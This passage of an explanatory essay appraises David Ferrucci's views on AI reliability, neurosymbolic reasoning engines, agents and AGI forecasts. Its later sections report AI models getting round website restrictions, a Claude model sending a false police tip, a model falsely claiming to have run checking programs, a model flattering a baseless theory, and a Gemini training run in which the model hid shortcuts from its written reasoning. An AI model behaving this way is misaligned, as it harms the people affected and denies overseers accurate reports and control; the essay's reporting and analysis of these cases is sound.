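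In an April 2024 interview with Life Stories, he put the problem more simply, saying that language models conflate language, logic and knowledge. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a coat after 40 days. The chatbot needs language to understand the question, knowledge of the shop's 30-day limit, and logic to see that 40 is more than 30. A language model does all of this at once, so when it wrongly says yes, it is hard to tell whether it misread the question, got the limit wrong or made a bad comparison. If the parts are separate, someone can check the limit and the comparison.

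He was excited all the same. He called the change revolutionary, said the age of AI was "really beginning now", and did not expect another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse. He also had fears, but described them only loosely. He said society has to work out which values it cares about, such as honesty and compassion, and stick to them. He saw AI as a tool that people should use to help humanity, not hurt it, and said, "It's really that simple." This is good advice for well-meaning people, but it doesn't protect anyone from misuse by others.

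### Agents and the electrical grid

In the first episode of Unqork's podcast, published on March 25, 2026, Ferrucci told the company's chief executive, Gary Hoberman, that nobody had expected AI to accelerate this quickly. By then companies were using AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can operate other software. Watson's customers had balked at a machine that gave a reliable probability instead of certainty. Now, he said, agents were "threatening to run entire enterprises" although nobody could say how likely they were to work.

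In Unqork's second episode, he explained that a chain of agents can compound a hallucination, meaning something false that a model presents as fact. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets a 20-step job right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. He also repeated his point about leverage, warning companies not to just count errors.

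When people ask what happens if AI takes down the electrical grid, his answer is still "don't give it control". In 2026 he added that people could get some of the benefit without handing over control by using AI to explore and something more predictable to act. A model might suggest hundreds of ways to reroute power after a storm. Engineers could test them in a simulation and turn the best one into an ordinary program that does the same thing every time. This is a better answer than the one he gave Ford, though it gives up some of the speed and flexibility that make agents attractive.

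Ferrucci also wants a human to be accountable for the result, and he predicted that people will never be able to sue an AI. But he sees a weakness in relying on human checkers. In an undated Unqork episode, apparently from the summer of 2026, he said that the more people trust someone else's work, the less carefully they check it. A checker might miss a disastrous error that would have been easy to spot.

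He does not seem to have given a date for AGI since 2019, or to have said whether AI could cause human extinction. At the 2022 debate, the computer scientist Jeff Clune gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, but neither VentureBeat nor *An epic AI Debate* (2022), by the debate's co-organizer Gary Marcus, gives a date from Ferrucci. Marcus writes that none of the speakers thought the AI of the time was anything like AGI.

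### How his remedy works

Ferrucci's remedy for unreliable language models is to combine them with a formal reasoning engine, software that derives answers from explicit rules by fixed procedures. In a scheduling problem, for example, a clinic might need one nurse each night from Monday to Wednesday, with Ana, Ben and Chloe working one night each. Ana can't work Monday, Ben can't work Wednesday, and Chloe would like Monday if possible.

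First, a language model turns the manager's request into precise rules. In Elemental Cognition's design, the rules are in Cogent, a restricted form of English in which every sentence has only one meaning, so the manager can read and correct them. A compiler then checks the rules for contradictions and translates them into logic.

Next, the engine solves the problem. There are six ways to assign three nurses to three nights, and the two rules allow three of them. Only one of the three gives Chloe her Monday, so the engine assigns Chloe to Monday, Ben to Tuesday and Ana to Wednesday. If no schedule had worked, the engine could have identified which rules clashed. Finally, a language model puts the result into ordinary English for the manager.

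A language model working alone might put Ana on Monday, miss the schedule that suits Chloe, or give a different answer each time. The engine prevents those errors, but it can't prevent errors in the rules it receives. Suppose the first model writes that Ben can't work *Tuesday*, when the only night he can't work is Wednesday. The engine will then put Chloe on Monday, Ana on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. That schedule is the best one under the rules the engine received, and the engine can correctly explain how it follows from them.

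The manager may also have forgotten a rule, for example that Ana is new and can't work alone. In Unqork's third episode, Ferrucci said that most requests leave things out and that AI fills the gaps with assumptions. He considers this the user's responsibility. The last model could also misreport a correct schedule, though the clinic can avoid this by displaying the engine's answer directly.

Ferrucci accepts that many problems have no rules that settle the answer. In 2026 he described health care as probabilistic, since a drug may work for 75% of patients. In Unqork's fourth episode he suggested comparing AI with whatever else could do the job. An AI that looks up Social Security numbers would be compared with an ordinary program that almost never fails, while self-driving cars would be compared with human drivers, and he was sure the cars would have far fewer accidents. Life Stories advertises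 his combined systems as offering greater protection from the potential dangers of AI. They do offer some protection from wrong answers, but a reasoning engine will work just as reliably for someone with bad intentions.

### The evidence for combining them

In *Beyond LLMs* (Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues, 2024), which Ferrucci co-wrote, Elemental Cognition compared its systems with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The paper calls the company's design an "LLM Sandwich" because language models sit on either side of the reasoning engine. The test problems involved assigning employees to projects, ordering the cities on a round-the-world air ticket, and planning the remaining semesters of a business degree. GPT-4 received the relevant rules in its instructions. A plan was valid if it broke no rules and optimal if no better plan existed.

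| Task | Problems | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 optimal | GPT-4 valid, hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 87 | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Air travel | 137 | 77% | 51% | 67% |
| Degrees | 40 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Elemental Cognition's systems scored 100% throughout. GPT-4 did best on travel, probably because visiting every city on one continent before moving to the next usually gives a valid route. When the researchers replaced the fare rules with just that rule of thumb, GPT-4's share of valid routes rose from 77% to 84%.

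The researchers then gave GPT-4 its own invalid plans to check and repair. It recognized only one of the 47 invalid project plans (2%) and 42% of the invalid degree plans. This part of the test was flawed, though, because it included no valid plans. A program that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%.

Developers had already written the rules accurately in Cogent, so the perfect scores show that the engine can solve a problem once somebody has stated it correctly. They are little evidence of how often a language model would get Ben's night wrong. The company was also testing its own product, and it admits that building such a system costs more than prompting a model. GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current agent can write a scheduling program and run it, which is what Ferrucci now recommends for about half the problems people give to language models.

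For a while, evidence from outside the company supported the same conclusion. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, compares OpenAI's o1 with Google's AlphaGeometry2, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine. AlphaGeometry2 made a breakthrough on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while o1 solved none.

Language models soon caught up. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language and using no symbolic engine. In another undated Unqork episode from 2026, Ferrucci said a language model mimics human reasoning and does not formally reason. If mimicry can produce correct proofs for new problems, the distinction matters less than he suggests, at least in mathematics. But people still had to check those proofs,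 so the case for a separate checker is as strong as before.

### His dates compared with events

Ferrucci's boldest forecast, from the 2018 film, was that a machine would be able to teach itself to understand by about 2021 to 2023. By his own judgment, this was too early. ChatGPT arrived within that period, but he did not think it had met his standard. He found GPT-3 unsatisfying in December 2022, and the 2024 paper says language models could not perform sound logical inference or reliably explain their reasoning.

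Language models have since done much better on his tests. The Olympiad problems are new every year, so the results are some evidence that the models can use what they have learned in a new setting, as his soccer test requires. That evidence is limited, because writing a proof is very different from making sense of a lacrosse game.

His best test was whether a machine can teach a person, and his own experience suggests that one can. He told Unqork that he knew nothing about composite laminate theory, which deals with layered materials, when he took on a large project in it. He said he would never have tried without AI. He now recommends treating AI as a "thought partner", which he was hoping to build in 2019.

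The dates he gave, about 2028 to Ford and about 2039 to Fridman, are still in the future. In March 2026 he said that nobody had expected AI to accelerate so quickly. This suggests that the later date was too cautious, since he chose it before the acceleration, but it doesn't show that the earlier one is right.

Two of his other opinions are harder to defend. In the summer of 2026 he told Unqork that AI was still moving quickly but slowing down compared with the previous few years. His guest in that episode, the insurance technology executive Stephen Lord, had just said that AI's abilities had turned a corner in the past 12 to 18 months and astonished him. That doesn't sound like a slowdown, although one user's impression is weak evidence. Ferrucci had also thought too much money was going into purely statistical learning, but most of the progress since then has come from language models,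 which grew out of it.

### Whether models know what they don't know

Ferrucci's daughter knew that she didn't understand electricity. Language models can be much worse at recognizing what they don't understand. GPT-4's failure to recognize its own bad project plans is an extreme but old example. As another example, Ferrucci told Unqork about a man he knew who had worked with a language model on a roughly 100-page theory of human argument. The model had supported all of it, but Ferrucci thought the theory had no meaningful grounding. After about half an hour of argument, the model withdrew its support and called the theory garbage.

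This supports his worry that people rely on these systems without knowing when they will fail. He says a crafty user can get a language model to produce almost any answer, so the second verdict may have been no better informed than the first. One conversation can't show how common the problem is, and the model did produce the objections when pressed. But his daughter noticed the gap in her knowledge without anyone arguing with her.

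### Whether machines do only what people program them to do

In 2018 Ferrucci doubted that a machine would pursue goals of its own unless somebody programmed it to. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam.

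This challenges his view. Nobody programmed Claude to mislead the police, and knowing its developers' intentions would not have been enough to predict what it did. But the behaviour doesn't show that Claude had adopted a goal of its own, let alone one hostile to people. It is closer to that of Russell's coffee machine.

The same incidents support his point about leverage. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and a false tip on a website can do much less harm than a false command to a power station. The company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is more or less "don't give it control". But most of these cases already had restrictions, and Claude got around them.

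### Whether a model's explanation is the real one

Ferrucci has become more suspicious of explanations since 2019. He told Unqork that language models, like people, often explain a prediction after the fact by constructing a flattering account of how they might have reached it. During his laminate project, a model's output falsely stated that it was writing and running programs to check its answers, and he lost ten hours or more. After proving the statement false, he demanded a written confession. The model produced one, which stated that it had lied and gave reasons.

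He has described this as an intentional lie. The model's confession is poor evidence of intent because, by his own account, it may be another explanation after the fact. Its false claim to have run programs is better evidence. He now asks for citations and has a second model check important answers without seeing the first conversation.

Google found a similar problem under more controlled conditions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better than it was.

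This supports Ferrucci's suspicion, although the increase came from a training mistake, and Google cites it as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. The same evidence raises a problem for his older idea that understanding is a social matter of convincing other people, because pressure to give acceptable reasons can change the reasons a model gives without changing what it does.

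His answer in 2026 is to make the system follow a set procedure and base the explanation on a record of the steps. A bank could do this for a loan with fixed rules about income and debt, and an applicant could then challenge the step that went against her. This is much harder when the decision depends on a prediction, such as whether she will lose her job next year. The record can show that the bank used the prediction, but the reasons for the prediction may be hidden inside the model.
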